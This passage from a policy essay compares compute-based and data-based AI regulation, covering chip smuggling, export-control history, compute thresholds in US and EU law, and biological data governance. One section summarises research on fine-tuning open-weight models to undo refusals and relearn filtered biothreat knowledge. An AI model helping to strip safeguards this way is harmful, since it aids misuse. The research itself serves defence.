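Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those figures unreliable. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments, worth only about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and says its count almost certainly understates the trade.

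Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite Epoch AI's estimate. The smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the controls kept the vast majority of chips out of China. But the smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total, and their computing power was comparable to all that xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time. A single buyer who held all of them could have run a serious AI project, although much of the evidence describes scattered sellers and customers.

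Some ways around the controls don't involve smuggling. US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located abroad, subject to restrictions on certain users and uses. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that both companies were Chinese-owned. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), the investigation also found that some such firms had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

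Governments can also change their minds about whom to exclude. In January 2026 the United States began to allow sales to China of chips no more powerful than NVIDIA's H200. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. A million H200s would equal about a million H100s in speed, which is more than the central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

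Chips are excludable because their holder can deny others access, but a government far from the holder has much less control over them. A domestic rule should be easier to enforce than an export ban, since a large data center has a fixed address and a grid connection, and its owner can't move it abroad to evade a fine.

### Counting the chips

Public counts of AI chips are rougher than the word "quantifiable" suggests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that companies mostly do not disclose exact sales, so analysts have to infer them from revenue and other evidence. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from its world total because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice (*Changelog*, 2026). The error was about 5 percent of the total and larger than the central estimate for smuggled chips.

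The H100-equivalent is an approximate unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by comparing chips' peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two H100s even if slow memory leaves it idle half the time.

A regulator that could demand sales records would avoid much of this guesswork, because NVIDIA knows how many chips it has shipped and data center operators know how many they have installed. Measuring the computation in a particular training run is a separate problem that matters for setting thresholds.

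### Using computation instead of other people's data

Another argument for focusing on computing power is that developers can increasingly use it to produce their own training data. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017). Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from millions of positions in games between people, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. Training adjusted its parameters to make the winning moves more likely. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

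Data law would have given a regulator no hold on those 4.9 million games, but the project still needed chips.

Developers now apply a similar method to language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by rewarding correct solutions to problems whose answers software could check. This stage of training used no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Models can also write ordinary training text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose training mixture included about 40 percent synthetic data of this kind.

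These language models still depend on human data more than AlphaGo Zero did. DeepSeek started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, much of it text that people wrote. Synthetic text also comes from models trained, directly or indirectly, on human writing. Data law can apply to that earlier material, but it is less useful when a company improves an existing model with problems and solutions it generated itself.

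Self-generated data also work best where a computer can easily check the answer. Software can check who won a game of Go or whether a program passes its tests, but establishing how a mutation changes the spread of a virus requires experimental data. Developers in biology therefore still depend on scarce measurements.

### Data as a lever

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make the opposing case in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They accept that data are easy to copy, often hard to withhold and increasingly possible to synthesize. They argue that governments can nevertheless act on the companies that produce, collect, sell and train on data. Their main proposals are:

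- "canary" strings planted in datasets, which help the owner detect whether a developer has trained on them without permission
- filtering harmful material out of training data
- reports by developers and data vendors on the datasets they use or sell
- better security for datasets and for the algorithms that generate data
- know-your-customer duties for data vendors, which would have to establish who is buying

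Most of these proposals would work without control over every copy of a dataset. A developer can filter its own training data even if the same material remains on the internet. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that hosting, documenting and curating it use up scarce resources. Regulators can deal with the organizations that do this work. The proposals are weakest against a developer that hides its activities, and a regulator might well need records of computing power to find that developer.

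The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before training protects a model better than teaching it afterward to refuse requests. The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The filter first searched for terms associated with biological threats. In some versions, a small language model then reviewed the documents containing those terms so that harmless ones could be kept. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

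The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after the original training had generally failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the methods the researchers compared it with.

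A rule based on computation could hardly have provided this protection. Training one of the models took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times less than 10^26. The 300-million-token attack took about 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in less than nine hours.

Filtering has clear limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from general biology. Filtering also has no effect on models whose developers don't do it.

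### Small biological models

AI models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text are the hardest case for rules based on computing power. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins after fewer than 10^23 operations of training. That was about a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023. A hundred H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed could do 10^23 operations in about a month, and they would draw at most 70 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to pick out.

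The 2023 US order tried to deal with this by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many harmless models of similar size, and AlphaFold 2 itself is a valuable tool for medical research.

Some developers have instead tried withholding data from the model. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. It then released the model's parameters. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained a weak ability to identify mutations that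 help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The result is less encouraging than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two experiments tested different kinds of knowledge and can't be compared directly. Anyone who wanted to reverse the exclusion could get the viral sequences, and a developer's filter does little about data that an attacker can download.

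Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control the most hazardous data at the source. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues propose sorting biological data into risk levels. Most data would remain open. The strictest controls would cover a narrow set that could help AI models predict or design dangerous properties of viruses, such as how easily they spread between people.

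Such data come closer to having the four properties than data in general do. Few laboratories can safely produce them, the experiments are expensive, and public funders often know about the work in advance. The laboratory can decide who gets a copy until the data are published. After that, others can copy and share them, so restrictions would mainly work on future data.

Officials could do serious harm if they drew the category of restricted data too broadly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began designing vaccines from it within days. Requiring every laboratory to apply for access could have delayed them. The case for restriction is much stronger for detailed measurements of which mutations make a virus more dangerous than for the genome of a virus already spreading.

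### Which risks each lever fits

Computing power is a better target for regulation than data when the risks arise mainly in the largest general-purpose models. Few companies can build these models, the data centres they use are visible, and developers can generate more and more of the training data themselves. Regulators could use a duty based on computation to identify such a project before anyone knew exactly what the finished model could do. The duty would be less useful once the developer released the parameters, because a single copy can run on relatively little hardware.

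Data are a better target for regulation than computing power when the danger depends on specific knowledge that developers can leave out of training data or laboratories can withhold. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models because it still offers some protection after release. It makes less sense for a skill such as programming, because attacking a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as building or defending one.

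A large model with dangerous biological knowledge may call for regulating both computing power and data. Regulators could use computing power to identify which developer to approach, then ask what data the developer had filtered out. Neither approach is likely to work well for a small biological model trained on sequences that are already public. In that case, governments may do better to require DNA synthesis companies to check what their customers are buying.

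## Earlier laws that regulated computation itself

Governments regulated computation long before anyone proposed rules for large AI models. In the 1970s, American states began punishing people who used someone else's computer without permission. In the 1990s, the US government limited the speed of computers that companies could sell abroad, and in the 2020s, states and counties argued over the machines that produce Bitcoin. These laws applied regardless of what data the machines processed.

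### Export limits on fast computers

The US government restricted exports of fast computers because foreign armed forces could use them to design weapons and break codes. The rules rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a maximum speed that exporters calculated from the machine's specifications.

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for Congress, exporting any computer above 195 MTOPS required a license in 1992. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in allied countries such as Canada and Japan needed no license, while buyers in countries such as Iran and North Korea could get almost nothing. The performance thresholds mattered most for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

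| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Exports that needed a license above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | To civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | To civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | To civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | To any buyer in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | To any buyer in tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | To any buyer in tier 3 |

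The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, officials chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the level that had required a license in 1992.

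The limits therefore followed which computers were on sale more closely than which were dangerous. Each time the president raised the limits, the law required a report to Congress on all military uses of computers up to the new level. A government-sponsored study listed 172 such uses up to 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO found only 22 in the president's report.

Apple used the export limits to advertise the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer it launched in 1999. In its commercial, Apple surrounded the machine with tanks and boasted that the US government had classified it as a weapon. Civilian buyers in tier 3 could already get computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a license, and a year later the fastest mass-market chip still reached only 3,000 to 4,000. The G4 can only have crossed a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS, above which military buyers in tier 3 needed a license and exporters had to notify the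 government of any sale there. Officials had already decided to raise that limit to 6,500, but a 1997 law made them wait six months after telling Congress, and the G4 went on sale during that wait.

In 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 games console because its graphics hardware might have helped to guide missiles. In *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, Muffett recalls when governments treated consoles as supercomputers, and predicts that they will one day cap how much computing power people may have at home. The export limits are a poor precedent for such a cap because they did not stop Americans from owning fast computers.

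### What the reviews found wrong with MTOPS

As early as 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor measure. In December 2000 GAO called it "outdated and invalid". The rating depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move data between its parts. Two machines with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two.

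Clusters were a bigger problem because the rules covered individual machines, and a buyer could connect many uncontrolled ones. By 1999, builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, when the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 12,300. Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, though running them without a vendor's software took a lot of manual work.

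GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board all recommended abandoning MTOPS. Supporters replied that it gave everyone a common classification, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, adopted weighted teraflops instead, which counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Today's AI chips do most of their work on much shorter numbers, so this measure would greatly understate their performance. A regulator who updates the threshold every year may still need to change the unit when computers start calculating differently.

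AI compute thresholds also become outdated, but clusters should be less of a problem for them. These thresholds usually count the total computation in a training run, which is the same whether the run uses one machine or thousands.

Officials also tried to regulate purpose through the export rules. Until August 2000, a military buyer in tier 3 faced a lower limit than a civilian one, so officials had to know who the buyer really was, and they often found out too late. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the rules, and a Chinese military research institute got one from Sun Microsystems. The Sun computer went back to the United States in 1997, and Russia moved the IBM computers to a commercial center in the same town after two years of negotiation. In early 2002, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, and an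 official testified that China had denied them access to some of the computers.

A fast computer was also less useful to a weapons program than the limits implied. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, and the few countries that have this data guard it closely. Keeping the data secret therefore achieved part of what the limits on computing power were meant to achieve.

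### Mining in New York and Montana

Governments have regulated cryptocurrency mining, a kind of computation, for its side effects. Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of payments to a public ledger. A machine combines the batch with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed formula and checks whether the output is small enough. If it isn't, the machine tries another number, trillions of times a second. The winner receives new bitcoins. This method, called proof of work, is designed to require a lot of computation, so it uses a great deal of electricity. The machines do no floating-point arithmetic, so a threshold measured in FLOP would not cover them.

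In November 2022 New York began a two-year pause on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied electricity directly to proof-of-work miners. Plants that already had permits could not renew them to supply more power to miners. Whether the law applied depended on the type of computation and where the electricity came from. It did not cover miners who bought power from the public grid, or cryptocurrencies that did not use proof of work. Ethereum had abandoned proof of work two months earlier, cutting its electricity use by more than 99 percent. The law also did not cover an AI developer with its own gas plant, even if the plant burned more gas than any miner's. Exempting such a developer makes little sense if the aim is to cut emissions, but legislators were responding to old power plants that had reopened to mine Bitcoin.

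Montana, by contrast, passed a law in 2023 that limited regulation of cryptocurrency mining. Neighbors of a mine near Missoula had complained about the noise of its cooling fans, and Missoula County had required miners to offset their electricity use with new renewable power. The state law barred utilities from charging miners special rates and local governments from singling them out, though people mining at home still had to obey ordinary noise rules. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the state passed a broader "Right to Compute Act" two years later.

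### The survey that a lawsuit stopped

In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles the government's energy statistics, tried to find out how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using. The agency wanted the information to prevent power cuts and price spikes in extreme weather, according to the Sierra Club, which supported it in court. The EIA already had the authority to collect such information, but approval normally takes several months because the public must have a chance to comment. The agency asked for emergency approval instead and got it within days. It cited a cold snap that had strained the grid and the rising price of Bitcoin, which might encourage more mining. Miners had to report their electricity use every month, starting on February 23.

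Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council sued on February 22 to stop the EIA's survey. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) recounts their argument that miners are among the first customers to switch off in a cold snap. A federal judge halted the survey on February 23, finding in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) that the agency's facts fell "far short" of an emergency. The EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The judge called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". On March 1 the government settled, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and to use the ordinary procedure for any similar survey.

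The order rested on the cost of answering the form, the threat of penalties and the lack of an emergency. The plaintiffs had argued that the form would expose business secrets, but the judge did not find that miners had a right to keep their electricity use secret. The EIA could have lawfully asked much the same questions if it had waited a few months.

The EIA moved more cautiously in 2026, when it turned to data centers in general. In March it announced voluntary trial surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies running data centers (EIA, 2026). Its administrator wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that a second round would follow, and then a mandatory national survey with public comment (EIA, 2026). On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of every US data center with at least one megawatt of computing equipment.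 Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the notice doesn't specify whether answering will be mandatory. The agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the survey, or almost nine hours each. Comments close in January 2027, three years after the emergency request.

### Where data centers may go and what they must report

One megawatt is a low threshold for AI. It would power roughly 800 H100s, which would need about ten years to complete 10^26 FLOP. The survey would therefore cover every large AI developer's data centers along with those of many banks and universities, but the government could not use it to distinguish between them. The trial questionnaires asked about electricity, backup power, cooling and servers, which an energy agency has good reason to ask about. Such an agency has no obvious grounds for asking whether a site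 is training a model that could help someone design a virus.

The European Union's reporting rule has the same limitation. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report every year how much energy and water they use and how much data goes in and out. They do not have to report what the data are or what the machines do with them.

Electricity grid rules can interrupt computation as well as measure it. In July 2026, the grid operator PJM proposed a registry of large electricity users in 13 states who could lose power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*).

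Local voters have gone further by trying to keep data centers out. On November 3, 2026, they voted on 41 local measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A town that rejects a data center cannot control what the company computes if it builds elsewhere.

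### Using someone else's computer

Laws against unauthorized use treat computing power as its owner's property. Courts did not accept this at first. In 1977 the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned the larceny conviction of Charles Lund, a graduate student who had used his university's computer for his dissertation without authorization. The court held that larceny covered goods but not computer time. The state legislature changed the law the next year.

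In 1985 the Supreme Court of Indiana cleared a city employee who had kept records of his private sales business on the city's computer. The city leased the machine at a flat rate, so the court reasoned that his use had cost it nothing. That reasoning works only if the machine has spare capacity, whereas on a busy AI cluster an intruder's job takes the place of someone else's.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 at first excluded fraud in which the offender gained only the use of a computer. In 1996 Congress narrowed the exclusion to use worth no more than $5,000 in a year. Obtaining more computer use than that by fraud can be a federal crime even if the offender copies no data.

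Cryptojacking, or secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, is the clearest modern case. In February 2018, attackers altered a reading aid used by more than 4,000 websites so that visitors' browsers mined the cryptocurrency Monero. One of the sites belonged to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The attackers wanted the visitors' processing power and didn't need their data. Thieves can take far more computing power from cloud companies. Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2024 after obtaining $3.5 million worth of cloud computing without paying and using it to mine about $1 million in cryptocurrency.

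Whether the computation is a crime depends on permission, and its purpose makes little difference. A technician at a college in Georgia faced criminal charges in 2001 for installing software that lent the college's idle computers to a volunteer code-breaking project. In the same month as the attack on the reading aid, the magazine Salon began offering readers a choice between seeing advertisements and letting their computers mine Monero. This was legal because readers could refuse. A phone maker usually gets permission through terms of use that few customers read, so these laws offer little help to people whose phones take part in computations they would have refused.

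## Computation thresholds: deciding who is regulated by how much they compute

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, usually in training, above which a developer has legal duties such as reporting a training run, testing the model or publishing a safety plan. The threshold determines which developers officials focus on, and the testing that follows is supposed to show which models are dangerous. A cap on training is a much stricter rule that would forbid runs above a certain size.

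The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It defines catastrophic risk separately, as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding, at least provisionally, that such a risk was imminent. A harmless model could therefore stay on sale however much computation went into it. But the bill would not cover a model trained with 10^25 operations even if it were dangerous, and critics of thresholds worry about this kind of mistake.

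### Estimating the computation in a training run

Developers usually estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the amount of computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six is the number of arithmetic steps per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two steps, because the model multiplies a signal by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. Training then takes four more steps to work backward from the model's error. It calculates how much of the error to pass back through the parameter to earlier parts of the model, and how the parameter should change. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition.

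Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a bit over a third of the 10^26 threshold in American laws.

One can check the result against records of chip use. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time for this model. At full speed, the chips would have completed about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the formula implies they ran at roughly 35 percent of full speed, which is normal for a large training run. An official who doubted a developer's figure could do the same calculation from a cloud company's bills.

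The formula can mislead when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model behind the reasoning experiments described earlier, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, wrongly placing the model far above the EU threshold.

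Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because the model generates the text it is trained on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six more to train on. Tokens from attempts that the developer discards still require the first two. Whether a company exceeds a threshold can therefore depend on which of these operations a law counts.

### The thresholds in December 2026

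| Rule | Threshold in operations | What it requires above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Reports on new models and serious incidents; a published safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
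| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | A published safety framework and incident reports from developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Reports, with audits and outside verification for bigger companies | In committee since July 2026 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach that amount, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities. The EU can therefore correct the classification errors it finds on either side of the threshold.

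In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to count training computation. Developers may use the 6ND formula or records of chip use, and their estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent. The count includes computation used to generate synthetic training data as well as the training itself. The guidelines also treat a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

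California's SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, counts the computing power used for a model's original training run and for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, so a start-up doesn't become one just by adapting another company's very large model.

Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists it with the California and New York laws as closely related state statutes that the FRONTIER Act would preempt. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required safety precautions for models above 10^26 operations whose training cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could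 give the public a false sense of security. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most pro-regulatory state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, began in June 2026 as part of a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody had formally introduced the draft by December. Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act instead in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was last referred to two House committees. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

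Who may change a threshold matters almost as much as where it starts, as the MTOPS limits on computer exports showed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that Congress could set a basic definition in statute and let an agency issue and update a more technical one. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a narrower power. The department would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account. But it could only raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model.

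### The case for counting computation

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that computation is the most suitable measure available for an initial filter. It correlates with what a model can do, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. They oppose using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach much the same view. (Heim is a co-author of that article too, so the two works are not independent endorsements.)

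The correlation comes from scaling laws, the finding that models predict text with fewer errors as developers increase parameters, training data and computation together. Pistillo and colleagues add that new abilities sometimes appear in surprising leaps. This uncertainty gives officials a reason to decide before release which models to examine, and the size of the training run is one of the few things they can know by then.

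The other main argument for computation thresholds is that they spare small developers, who can't afford to reach them. At 40 percent of full speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, more than nearly all universities, hobbyists and small companies can afford. But 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. The argument is therefore much stronger for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for the European one of 10^25.

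A law could also cover models based on what they can do. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the federal government access to models that have certain capabilities, without setting a computation threshold. Capabilities are a better measure of danger than computation, but a law based on them is much harder to apply. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, and a developer that would rather not be covered has little reason to test thoroughly.

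Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could also use training compute without a new statute. If a model harms someone, a judge might treat the size of the training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

### Hooker's case against

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between computation and capability is uncertain and keeps changing.

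One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, released in 2023. Within a year, much smaller models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, were outperforming it. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23, or about a fifth as much. Better data and techniques had more than made up for the smaller amount of computation. Hooker also points out that developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to work through a problem, neither of which adds to the computation counted for training.

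Hooker's remedies are milder than her criticism, since she recommends thresholds that change with the field instead of fixed ones, and an index that combines computation with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler would accept much of this, because they want computation only as a first filter. They disagree with her mainly about how many dangerous models would get past the filter and how many harmless ones it would stop, and evidence since 2024 bears on both questions.

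### How many models are above each threshold

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only one or two known models were clearly above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Very few had reached 10^26 by then, and xAI's Grok 3 was the clearest case. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models of late 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold.

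In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. They also tried a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, a roughly stable number.

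Raising the threshold as training runs grow keeps a regulator's workload manageable, but whether it makes sense depends on the risk. If the worry is that the newest models will have abilities no earlier model had, officials should follow the largest training runs and stop regulating models that fall below the new threshold. But a model that could help someone make a virus is no safer once larger models overtake it. To guard against that risk, the threshold should stay where it is or come down, even if hundreds of models end up above it.

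Hundreds of models can also come from a smaller number of companies. A developer that trains ten versions of a model has ten entries on the list but needs only one safety team.

### The same result with less computation

Efficiency gains are strong evidence for Hooker's view. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 a little over two years later. Given their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months per halving, this tenfold reduction would take between about one and a half and four years.

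A fixed threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the computation. DeepSeek reported better scores for its model than for Llama on most of the tests the company ran, yet only Llama was above the EU threshold. For this reason, *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that definitions based on FLOP may not last, and lists alternatives such as test scores, revenue and numbers of users.

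However, small developers may have gained less than these figures suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations and found that most of the improvement came from changes that help larger models more, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They conclude that the efficiency of small models has improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

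The companies with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms. They have used these algorithms to build more capable models with more computation, which is why the largest training runs have grown to around 10^27 FLOP instead of shrinking. New abilities still tend to appear in the largest runs first and become affordable to others later. A computation threshold can help a government find the first model with a dangerous ability, but it becomes much less useful for finding later models with the same ability.

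### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens the delay further. In January 2025 DeepSeek compared two ways of teaching mathematics to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 percent on a US competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after training on worked solutions from R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The full training set, which also covered other subjects, had about 800,000 examples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, training on the set twice would take roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less than the EU threshold.

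Current methods of counting computation include the smaller model's own training and, in the EU, the computation spent generating the examples, but not the computation used to train the larger model that wrote them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's experiment would have cost far less. A much lower threshold would extend the law to many ordinary developers, since training small models on the outputs of large ones is common.

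Rules for the stronger model's owner may work better. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that large developers watch for unauthorized distillation of their models and have channels for reporting it to the government and to each other. A developer can see when one customer requests millions of worked solutions, though nobody can monitor this for a model whose parameters are already public.

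### Capability from reinforcement learning and inference

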